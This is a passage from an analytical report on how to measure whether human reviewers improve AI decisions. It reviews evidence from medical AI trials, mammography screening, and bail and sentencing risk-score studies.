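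Planting cases can also improve the performance it is meant to measure. People are more likely to miss things when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls when only a tenth of the displays contained one. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added displays with known targets and told the students afterwards where those targets were. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was mostly limited to the kind the researchers planted more often. So planting inflated incomes in loan files might make a clerk better at spotting inflated incomes without helping her notice a missing hospital letter.

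Searching for letters is much simpler than judging a loan, but Becker and colleagues cite research finding the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. If the effect also applies to reviewers of AI, the catch rate will fall as the AI improves, because the AI's errors will become rarer. The earlier example kept the catch rate at 40 percent when the AI's error rate fell from 5 to 1 percent. If the catch rate also fell, to 20 percent, the reviewer could wrongly override only about 0.2 percent of correct decisions before doing net harm.

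This is also a reason to be careful with laboratory studies. Researchers often include many errors so that they don't need thousands of cases, and this probably makes the errors easier to catch. Participants also know they are being watched, and Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which people found more targets when researchers filmed them. A reviewer may well do better in a two-hour study than in routine work that nobody checks.

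### Outcomes nobody sees

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose that 185 of the clerk's 485 overrides turned refusals into loans, and that 120 of those borrowers repaid. The other 300 turned approvals into refusals, and the bank never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. In its records, she was right 120 times and wrong 65 times, so she appears to help. But if 220 of the 300 people she refused would have repaid, she was right 200 times and wrong 285 times, and the bank would keep her because its records omit most of her mistakes.

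One solution is to lend to a random sample of the people the reviewer refused and see whether they repay. That costs money, but a large bank could afford it. A court could hardly release a random sample of defendants whom its judges thought dangerous. Alur and colleagues reduced the problem because they could see whether patients sent home returned to hospital within 30 days, and because different specialists decided on treatment after admission. Their method still doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome. For example, a patient who recovers because a doctor admitted her may look in the records like someone who never needed to be admitted.

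### When people disagree about the right answer

In other fields, everyone can see the outcome but people disagree about what the answer should have been. Yorke compared the answers of eight versions of a language model with topic labels that people had assigned years earlier. On 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same answer and it differed from the human label. The versions may share a mistake, but the human label may not be the only reasonable answer. If a reviewer accepted the model's answers to those questions, a tester using the human labels would conclude that she had missed 191 errors.

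Leaving out the disputed cases doesn't solve this. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight versions agreed, the main version's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, although its answers hadn't changed. A company that did this would make its AI look more accurate and remove many of the cases where a person's judgment might have mattered most.

Some goals are hard to include in any score. The formula can count delay against review and give extra weight to wrongly refusing someone who is destitute. But it has no obvious place for whether the applicant got a fair hearing, because an unfair hearing isn't an error in the result. Alur and colleagues recognise this and caution that their test shouldn't be taken as a recommendation to automate a decision.

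### Averages that hide different groups

The 10,000 cases might include 9,000 people from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority that the AI handles badly. Suppose the reviewer's 200 corrections and 285 mistakes fall as follows:

| | AI's errors | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (9,000 people) | 360 | 120 | 270 | −150 |
| Minority (1,000 people) | 140 | 80 | 15 | +65 |
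| Everyone | 500 | 200 | 285 | −85 |

Removing the reviewer would reduce total errors by 85 but increase errors for the minority by 65. A prejudiced reviewer could have the opposite effect, helping the majority and harming the minority. A regulator who looked only at the total couldn't tell these situations apart. In this example, the bank could keep review for cases like the minority's if the law allowed it to treat the groups differently. Otherwise, it might be better to improve the model for that group.

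Measuring results separately for each group requires more cases, and someone has to decide which groups and which kind of unfairness to examine. Langer and colleagues ask whether a tool for monitoring fairness has succeeded if it detects only one kind of violation.

A reviewer's added value may also depend on experience. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied doctors using AI that highlights possible polyps during camera examinations of the bowel. Less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had the AI and in 39.5 percent with it. Doctors who had done more than 1,000 examinations showed no significant change. The study measured how much the AI helped the doctors, but its results suggest that a catch rate measured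 on trainees may be a poor guide to consultants, or the reverse.

### Reviewers change as they work with AI

Even a perfect measurement may not stay correct for long. A reviewer who has used a system for a year may trust it too much, or have become so tired of false alarms that she ignores it. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of their 274 trials dealt with this kind of change. They propose separating four effects, which are easiest to see with invented figures for doctors six months into a trial:

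| Doctors' experience of the AI | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80 |
| Using it for the first time today | 88 |
| Have used it throughout | 85 |
| Used it throughout, but without it today | 76 |

The immediate effect is how much the AI changes the performance of a doctor who has never used it before, here a gain of 8. The habituation effect is how much long use changes doctors' performance with the AI, a loss of 3. These add up to the global effect, the hospital's gain of 5 compared with never having introduced the AI. The skilling effect is how much long use changes doctors' performance without the AI, a loss of 4.

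All four effects concern assistance, but habituation also applies directly to review. Suppose the AI alone gets 87 decisions right. New users then add 1 correct decision, while long-term users subtract 2. The habituation effect compares new and long-term users, who both have the AI, so it is also the change in their added value, provided the AI's own accuracy stays the same. A regulator who tested these doctors in their first week would conclude that review helped, even though it would be doing harm six months later.

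Many trials randomise by case, so the same doctor has the AI for one patient and not for the next. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give misleading results, because what the doctor learns or forgets while using the AI affects her work without it. In the invented figures, such a trial would compare scores near 85 with scores near 76 and could suggest a benefit closer to 9 than to the true 5. Wang and Baiocchi would instead randomise the doctors. Some would always have the AI, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at different times. This design requires more doctors and estimates the overall effect less precisely. It also assumes that nobody updates the software during the trial, which may be unrealistic for many current systems.

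The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers only examinations done without the AI. In the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months afterwards, when they were using the AI on other days, they found one in 22.4 percent.

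If the AI caused that fall, it also illustrates Wang and Baiocchi's warning. The clinics were in a trial that compared days with AI to days without it. The doctors had got worse on the days without AI, so a comparison with those days would make the AI look more useful than it was.

The evidence for a loss of skill is suggestive but not strong. The researchers did not randomise when the clinics adopted the AI, and the patients seen afterwards were somewhat younger, though the drop in detection remained after adjusting for age and sex. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that other factors might explain the result.

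Pedersen and colleagues, whose team included a researcher from the Polish study, found no significant loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it. The rate among less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination.

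The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might be temporary. But their study could have missed a modest loss, particularly among the trainees. They were gaining experience throughout, and some did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

Neither team measured how often doctors noticed polyps that the AI had missed, which would be a reviewer's catch rate. Doctors who find fewer polyps on their own would presumably also notice fewer of the AI's misses, but researchers would have to test that separately.

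## What trials in medicine show

Most trials of medical AI measure only assistance gain, or how much the AI helps the doctor. The trials that also show what the doctor adds to the AI have mostly used written cases and older models. But researchers have run many similar experiments outside medicine, and the results follow a pattern.

### Who is better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from several fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Some had several versions, which brought the total to 370 results. Supporters of the *JAMA* argument for autonomous medical AI rely on this analysis.

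The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common unit called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. It also includes a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means one group averaged 2.3 points lower than the other. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

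On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), a substantial assistance gain. But they did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second figure only approximates added value, because the human was sometimes the better of the two.

Where the AI was better than the people, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). Where the people were better, the combination did better than the people alone (*g* = 0.46), and presumably outperformed the AI by even more.

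One team tested the same set-up on two tasks and found that adding people to the AI lowered accuracy on one and raised it on the other. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73 percent accurate, people alone were 55 percent accurate, and people advised by the AI reached 69 percent, 4 points below the AI alone. At identifying birds, the AI alone was again 73 percent accurate, but people alone reached 81 percent and people with AI 90 percent, 17 points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

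This is a problem for human-review mandates because organisations have most reason to adopt an AI when it outperforms their staff, and in those cases the staff tended to make the results worse.

Humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), which is what reviewers must do under most mandates. Explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence level made no significant difference, although Article 14 of the AI Act relies on overseers interpreting the output correctly. But nearly 98 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts the result at any particular hospital or bank.

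### Whether reviewers had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the average is too pessimistic. They re-examined the 74 papers Vaccaro and colleagues used and found that a typical participant handled about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included versions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

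With that feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). Both figures could be due to chance, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative. The contrast was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. People and AI together then did worse than the better of the two without feedback (*g* = −0.31) and better with it (*g* = 0.30), though the gain rests on only 24 results. Perhaps people can't tell whether an explanation is reliable until they have seen how often the AI is right.

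None of the experiments randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the feedback studies could explain the difference. Walter's experiment with a biased algorithm did find that feedback improved people's decisions, which makes it more plausible that feedback is the explanation. But a doctor in an emergency department may never hear what was wrong with a patient she admitted. If real reviewers get little feedback, the discouraging experiments may be the more realistic ones.

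### Doctors with a language model

The first well-known trial of doctors using a language model dates from 2024. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, against 74 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, though that figure came from only three attempts at each case.

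Goh's team published a second trial in 2025, on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. This time GPT-4 helped, as doctors who had it scored 41 percent and doctors without it scored 34 percent. But GPT-4 alone scored 42 percent, so the doctors added essentially nothing to it. Doctors also took longer when they used GPT-4, according to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*.

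Newer models quickly made those figures out of date. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the same five management cases to o1-preview, a later OpenAI model, which scored 89 percent. They did not test doctors who could see o1-preview's answers. Such doctors might have scored close to 89 percent by accepting nearly all the answers, or lost much of the model's advantage by preferring their own plans.

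One explanation for the disappointing 2024 result was that the doctors didn't know how to get good answers out of GPT-4. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case independently, listed where it and the doctor agreed or disagreed, and criticised both sets of diagnoses. They tested it on 70 American doctors with the same six written cases. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

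Doctors scored 75 percent without AI, 82 percent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 percent when it gave the first. The new design clearly helped them, but they still did not beat the AI alone, which averaged 87 percent. Only 8 percent of these doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial, so some of the improvement may come from their experience with such tools rather than the new design.

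A dermatology study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), gives the most detail on how doctors' individual answers change after they see an AI's answer. In the study, 46 doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 exam questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of that gain may have come simply from thinking again.

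Chanda and colleagues note that the doctors using CORA were no more accurate than CORA alone. Their published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, while the doctors using it were right in 608. The doctors' added value was −36 decisions, or about −5 percentage points.

The table puts the four trials together. All scores are percentages, and all the cases were written ones.

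| Test | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Assistance gain | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (2024) | 74 | 76 | 92 | +2 | −16 |
| Managing patients (2025) | 34 | 41 | 42 | +7 | −1 |
| Diagnosis, AI's opinion first (2026) | 75 | 85 | 87 | +10 | −2 |
| Diagnosis, AI's opinion second (2026) | 75 | 82 | 87 | +7 | −5 |
| Dermatology questions (2026) | 71 | 83 | 88 | +12 | −5 |

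The added-value figures in the middle three rows are small enough to be due to chance. In those trials, doctors seem neither to have improved the AI's answers nor to have done them much harm. The assistance gains fit the wider literature. Bokov and colleagues report that in meta-analyses from 2026, doctors generally did better with language models than without them. They also warn that studies with favourable results may have been more likely to be published.

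### Too little trust and too much

CORA made 92 errors, and the doctors reached the right answer in 31 of those cases, a catch rate of 34 percent. They also turned 67 of its 644 correct answers into wrong ones, a false override rate of about 10 percent. At the same catch rate, they would have matched CORA's accuracy only if they had turned fewer than 5 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones.

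In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's right one. So although the paper's title warns of false reliance, the doctors did worse than the AI mainly because they didn't trust it enough.

Doctors still sometimes trusted CORA too much, and the cited passages may have made this worse. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The passages helped when CORA was right. Doctors who had been wrong switched to its answer 77 percent of the time if a passage seemed to support it and 34 percent of the time otherwise.

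The finding about wrong advice rests on just 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't randomise which answers came with convincing passages, so the questions with a misleading passage may have been harder. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a similar result. In its study of nearly 800 people using an AI dermatology tool, fluent explanations made laypeople trust the AI whether or not it was right. Clinical training greatly weakened this effect but didn't eliminate it.

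This complicates the advice to help reviewers by showing them the AI's evidence. The evidence often looks weaker when the AI is wrong, which is useful. The doctors were much more likely to judge that CORA's passages supported its answer when the answer was correct. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without supporting the AI's conclusion, and a busy doctor may not notice.

### Doctors can mislead the AI

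A doctor can also lower the AI's accuracy by showing it their own diagnoses before it answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors in the second-opinion group pasted in their own answers along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to ignore these and do its own analysis, but its second opinion still partly repeated the doctor's first. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them, and 3 percent of the time when it hadn't.

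In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on simulations of 61 published hospital cases. When the researchers supplied a list of possible diagnoses that omitted the correct one, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, the kind of model many earlier trials used, and close to zero for the best recent models.

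Good input had a larger effect in the other direction. When given an expert's list of diagnoses, the models included the correct one 20.4 points more often. But the correct diagnosis was on that list, so some of the models may just have copied it.

The study used scripted inputs instead of real doctors, so it doesn't measure how much any doctor adds, but it does affect how to measure that. If a hospital scores its AI on answers given after a doctor has typed in her theory, the AI-alone figure already includes the doctor's influence. A comparison against that figure would miss any harm or help she caused by steering the AI.

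### When the AI stops working

A hospital might accept a few extra errors while its AI works normally if its doctors would notice when it malfunctioned. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice, using recorded heart sounds. The 48 participants classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

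The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests, then lowered its accuracy in stages. It was correct on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last stage, the researchers also showed a picture of a different recording with each sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

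In the first stage, participants were right 81 percent of the time, 9 points less than the AI. In the last stage, the AI was always wrong and participants were right 58 percent of the time. Their added value therefore went from negative to positive as the AI's accuracy fell.

Yet only six participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had got worse. The rest had rejected a lot of bad advice on individual recordings without concluding that the AI was faulty.

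Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the researchers could measure how well people did unaided. In the last three stages, people with the AI did worse than that, and would have done better to switch it off. Overriding the AI case by case was a poor substitute for noticing that it was failing and going back to working alone.

If a hospital's AI were always in either the first condition or the last, then on these figures review would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were in total failure more than about 13 percent of the time, and no hospital would knowingly keep such a system. But real faults are usually subtler, and a missed heart defect may do far more harm than a false alarm. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should also monitor results across many patients, since a change that no single doctor notices may be obvious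 in the totals.

The EDPS recommends making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The study also tested this remedy, and it did not improve results. In the last stage, participants who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's advice first.

Everett and colleagues also found no benefit from having doctors form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Their two groups had similar overall scores, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Two small laboratory studies can't rule out that the remedy works, and it might help doctors keep their skills, but a regulator shouldn't assume that it makes review more accurate.

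### Where people do improve on the AI

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that doctors know things AI doesn't. The study compared 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had made on 2,133 written cases with five language models' diagnoses of the same cases. Four of the five models beat the average doctor. But adding even one doctor's answers to a model's generally improved the result, and mixed groups of doctors and models did better than groups of only doctors or only models.

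This worked because doctors and models tend to make different mistakes. The models' lists of five diagnoses omitted the correct one in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. Individual doctors had listed it in roughly a third of the cases a model missed, and often put it first. A review process that drew on what the doctors knew could catch many errors.

However, the doctors in the study never saw the models' answers, so they could not review them. Instead, a formula combined the two lists, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list and to sources that had been accurate on other cases. The study therefore measures how much a doctor's information adds when a formula decides how much weight to give it. A doctor with the power to override would have to recognise which cases the model had got wrong, and the trials above suggest that doctors struggle to do this.

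A hospital that adopted the formula would probably get better diagnoses, if the same pattern holds for current models. But this wouldn't qualify as human review under most mandates, because the final answer would come from a calculation that no doctor could overrule. It might also be hard to tell a patient which doctor had made the diagnosis.

Reviewers have done better at editing text. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations of end-of-life care in intensive care that were written by doctors, written by AI, or drafted by AI and revised by doctors. The explanations were for invented scenarios, and thirty healthcare professionals rated their medical validity. An estimated 85 percent of ratings for the revised drafts were at least 4, compared with 65 percent for the doctors' own texts and 53 percent for the AI's.

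Here both the assistance gain and the added value were positive. The researchers worked at one hospital and measured what professionals thought of the texts, not whether families understood them better. Still, the result fits a finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that humans and AI together did slightly better than either alone at creating things (*g* = 0.19), although that gain could have been chance. A doctor revising a draft can correct one sentence and keep the rest, whereas a reviewer with a small doubt about a yes-or-no decision can only accept or reverse it.

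### Tests with real patients

Brodeur and colleagues also compared AI with doctors on 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. At three points in each patient's stay, OpenAI's o1 and two senior doctors listed possible diagnoses from the written record. Two other doctors judged the lists without being told which were the AI's, and they could rarely tell.

When patients arrived and their records contained the least information, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or something very close in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 and 50 percent for the two doctors. By the time patients were admitted to a ward, the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 82 percent and the doctors at 79 and 70 percent.

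This measures neither added value nor assistance gain, because nobody worked with the AI. The pattern in the pooled experiments suggests, but doesn't show, that doctors reviewing o1's lists would have made them somewhat worse on average. The AI also relied on nurses and doctors, who had already questioned the patients, examined them and written down what seemed important. Wachter thinks people overlook this work. Emergency doctors also often have to decide who needs treatment first or who can go home, which may matter more at that moment than the exact diagnosis.

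Trials in ordinary clinics have mostly tested AI as an aid. *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* (Medcalf) reports a British trial in which family doctors received a stethoscope that uses AI to detect heart disease. Heart failure diagnoses didn't rise significantly overall, mainly because many doctors didn't use the device consistently. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes clinicians in Nairobi who had an AI tool check their work, so the AI was the reviewer. Such trials can show whether there is an assistance gain in real patients, but they can't show added value.

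### Replacing a second reader

The largest trial was in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, a practice called double reading. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software assessed each scan, determined whether one radiologist or two should read it, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

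Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent under standard practice. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so the same share of healthy women got a false alarm. AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload, by 44 percent in interim results, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

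The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it. Reports have called this a 12 percent reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI screening was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and it did.

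These results are excellent, but both sides of the dispute about human review can misuse them. The trial measures a kind of assistance gain by comparing a screening programme that used AI and fewer human readings with one that used only people. It doesn't show that radiologists are unnecessary, because radiologists read every scan in both groups, or that they improve on the AI, because no group used AI alone.

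The trial is also evidence about how many reviewers a law should require. A law requiring two radiologists to read every mammogram would have prohibited the arm that found more cancers, while a law requiring only one would have allowed both arms. That arm removed some second readings and also gave radiologists help with detection, so the second readings may still have been useful, and a programme with AI and two radiologists for every scan might have found even more cancers. But a health service could reasonably use this evidence to drop the second reading for scans that the AI rates as low-risk.

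To measure what the remaining radiologist adds, researchers would have to evaluate the software's own decisions on the same women, then follow those women long enough to find the cancers missed at screening. They would also have to choose the score at which the software alone would call a woman back. That choice matters a great deal because nearly everyone screened is healthy. A radiologist might find few cancers that the software missed but still spare many women an unnecessary biopsy by dismissing its false alarms.

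*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a more direct test, a randomised study of chest X-ray reading by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard with 227 radiologists. On one standard measure of how well a reader separates sick patients from healthy ones, the AI alone did better than 78 percent of the radiologists. Giving them its advice did not improve their performance on average, so most of them probably still did worse with the AI than it did alone. Rajpurkar attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning they gave the AI's advice less weight than it deserved.

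The advice helped when the AI was confident and the radiologist was unsure, but it did harm when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that the AI should read the X-rays it is confident about, and that radiologists should read the rest and see its advice only when they are unsure. The Swedish approach also sorts scans by risk, but under Rajpurkar's proposal no radiologist would read some of the images, so a mandate for human review of every image would prohibit it.

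## What studies of courts, benefits, policing and hiring show

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble if released, whereas a doctor who overrules an AI can often learn later what was wrong with the patient. Researchers evaluating the judge's decisions lack the same information, which is known as the selective labels problem, and the main court studies deal with it in different ways.

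The software in most of these studies is also simpler than the word "AI" suggests. It is usually a checklist that adds up points for things like age, past convictions and missed court dates.

### Judges who overrule a bail score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, a report gave the judge two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

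A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them arrested again, even if she predicts as well as the algorithm. The researchers therefore compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared her results with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

The judge had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so nobody had seen how they would behave if released. But the court's rota assigned cases more or less at random, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their cases show how that group behaves when almost all of them go free. Where no judge had released the whole group, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 percent. Without this step, anywhere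 from 0 to 98 percent of the judges could have done worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

In a study of pretrial release decisions, judges' overrides of an algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override.

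The average judge did worse than the software, though a minority clearly improved on it. A court might want to leave discretion only to those judges, but the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge.

### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In half of the first hearings, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal record, along with a recommendation to release the arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. In the other half, the judge saw neither. The analysis covers 1,891 cases, only part of the trial.

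Randomising the score solves one part of the missing-outcomes problem. Suppose that *N* people in every hundred would commit no new crime if released on a signature. Judges without the score release 60 of them and judges with it release 58, so they demand bail unnecessarily from *N* − 60 and *N* − 58 people respectively. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when they are compared. The judges with the score made two more unnecessary demands per hundred cases.

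The algorithm alone is harder to assess because it never decided anyone's bail. In 21 percent of the cases decided without the score, it would have required bail for someone the judge released, and the researchers could see what those people did next. In another 9 percent, it would have released someone for whom the judge required bail, and nobody can know how those people would have behaved if released without it. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst possibilities, and preferred one decision-maker only if it did better in both.

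Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. But following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail much more often than the judge's decisions did, whether or not the judge saw the score. On that measure, the assistance gain was roughly zero and the judge's added value was positive, the reverse of the usual result for doctors. If a regulator had to drop either the judge or the software, these figures would be a reason to drop the software.

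How the unaided judge and the score alone compare overall depends on how the errors are weighted. For new crimes of any kind, the judge was clearly better only if demanding bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then offends. For new violent crimes, the threshold is 0.35 (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, the longer preprint), so the judge did better even if both errors count equally. The score alone was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

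*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, found that showing judges the score changed their decisions but did not significantly affect new criminal activity, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, judges released 45 percent on a signature when they could see the score and 58 percent when they could not. Across all cases, new criminal activity followed in 28 percent with the score and 27 percent without it.

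Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score was poor at separating high-risk people from low-risk ones, and bail seemed to deter very few people. They estimate that only about 5 percent of those arrested would misbehave after one bail decision but not after another. This also weakens the accuracy figures, which count bail as the correct decision for anyone who would have offended after a simple release, even if he would have offended after paying bail too.

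Different tools may explain the seemingly contradictory results from the two places. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own score and tested it on local defendants, and the score predicted misconduct nearly as well as more sophisticated machine learning. Dane County used a score developed for many places, and it worked badly there. People improved on the weak tool and worsened the results of the strong one, as Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments would suggest.

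The studies also set the algorithm's cut-off differently. In Dane County, the researchers used the score's own cut-off for bail, which was stricter than the judge's. A more lenient cut-off might have avoided many of the unnecessary demands for bail. Angelova and colleagues removed the difference in strictness by giving the algorithm the same release rate as each judge.

### Overrides that serve another purpose

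By law, bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges have other aims, so an override that looks like a mistake on one measure may be deliberate.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a risk score that Virginia introduced statewide in July 2002. Eligible drug, theft and fraud offenders with low scores, who were meant to be the safest quarter, received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. Judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of them.

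Stevenson and Doleac dealt with unseen outcomes by comparing groups of offenders rather than grading individual decisions. They measured reconvictions before and after the score was introduced, among offenders who were eligible for it and offenders who weren't. They counted reconvictions in the three years after sentencing, including any time in prison, when a person could commit few new crimes. This is a sensible way to test whether a sentencing policy prevents crime, but it can't show which judge was right about which defendant. They also chose not to guess what imprisoned people would have done if free.

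They found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending. It didn't reduce imprisonment overall either, and judges seemed to use it less as time went on. (One Virginia judge, asked about risk scores in an earlier study, said "I also don't go to psychics.")

Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young people. Youth is one of the best predictors of future crime, so young defendants get high scores. But with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to avoid jail or prison. In practice, the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to older defendants, and a simulation suggested that full compliance would have raised it by 15. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports that strict adherence would have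 reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

A regulator who scored judges only on reoffending would count this leniency as an error, though many people think a 19-year-old deserves it. Racial differences in how judges used the same discretion are much harder to defend. Among defendants with higher scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to show leniency to black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. In the courts that responded most to the score, black defendants' sentences rose by roughly 17 percent relative to white defendants'.

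Stevenson and Doleac think earlier research may have mistaken such choices for bad predictions. A simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24 percent without jailing more people before trial. If judges won't jail young people because of a risk score, the actual reduction in crime will be smaller.

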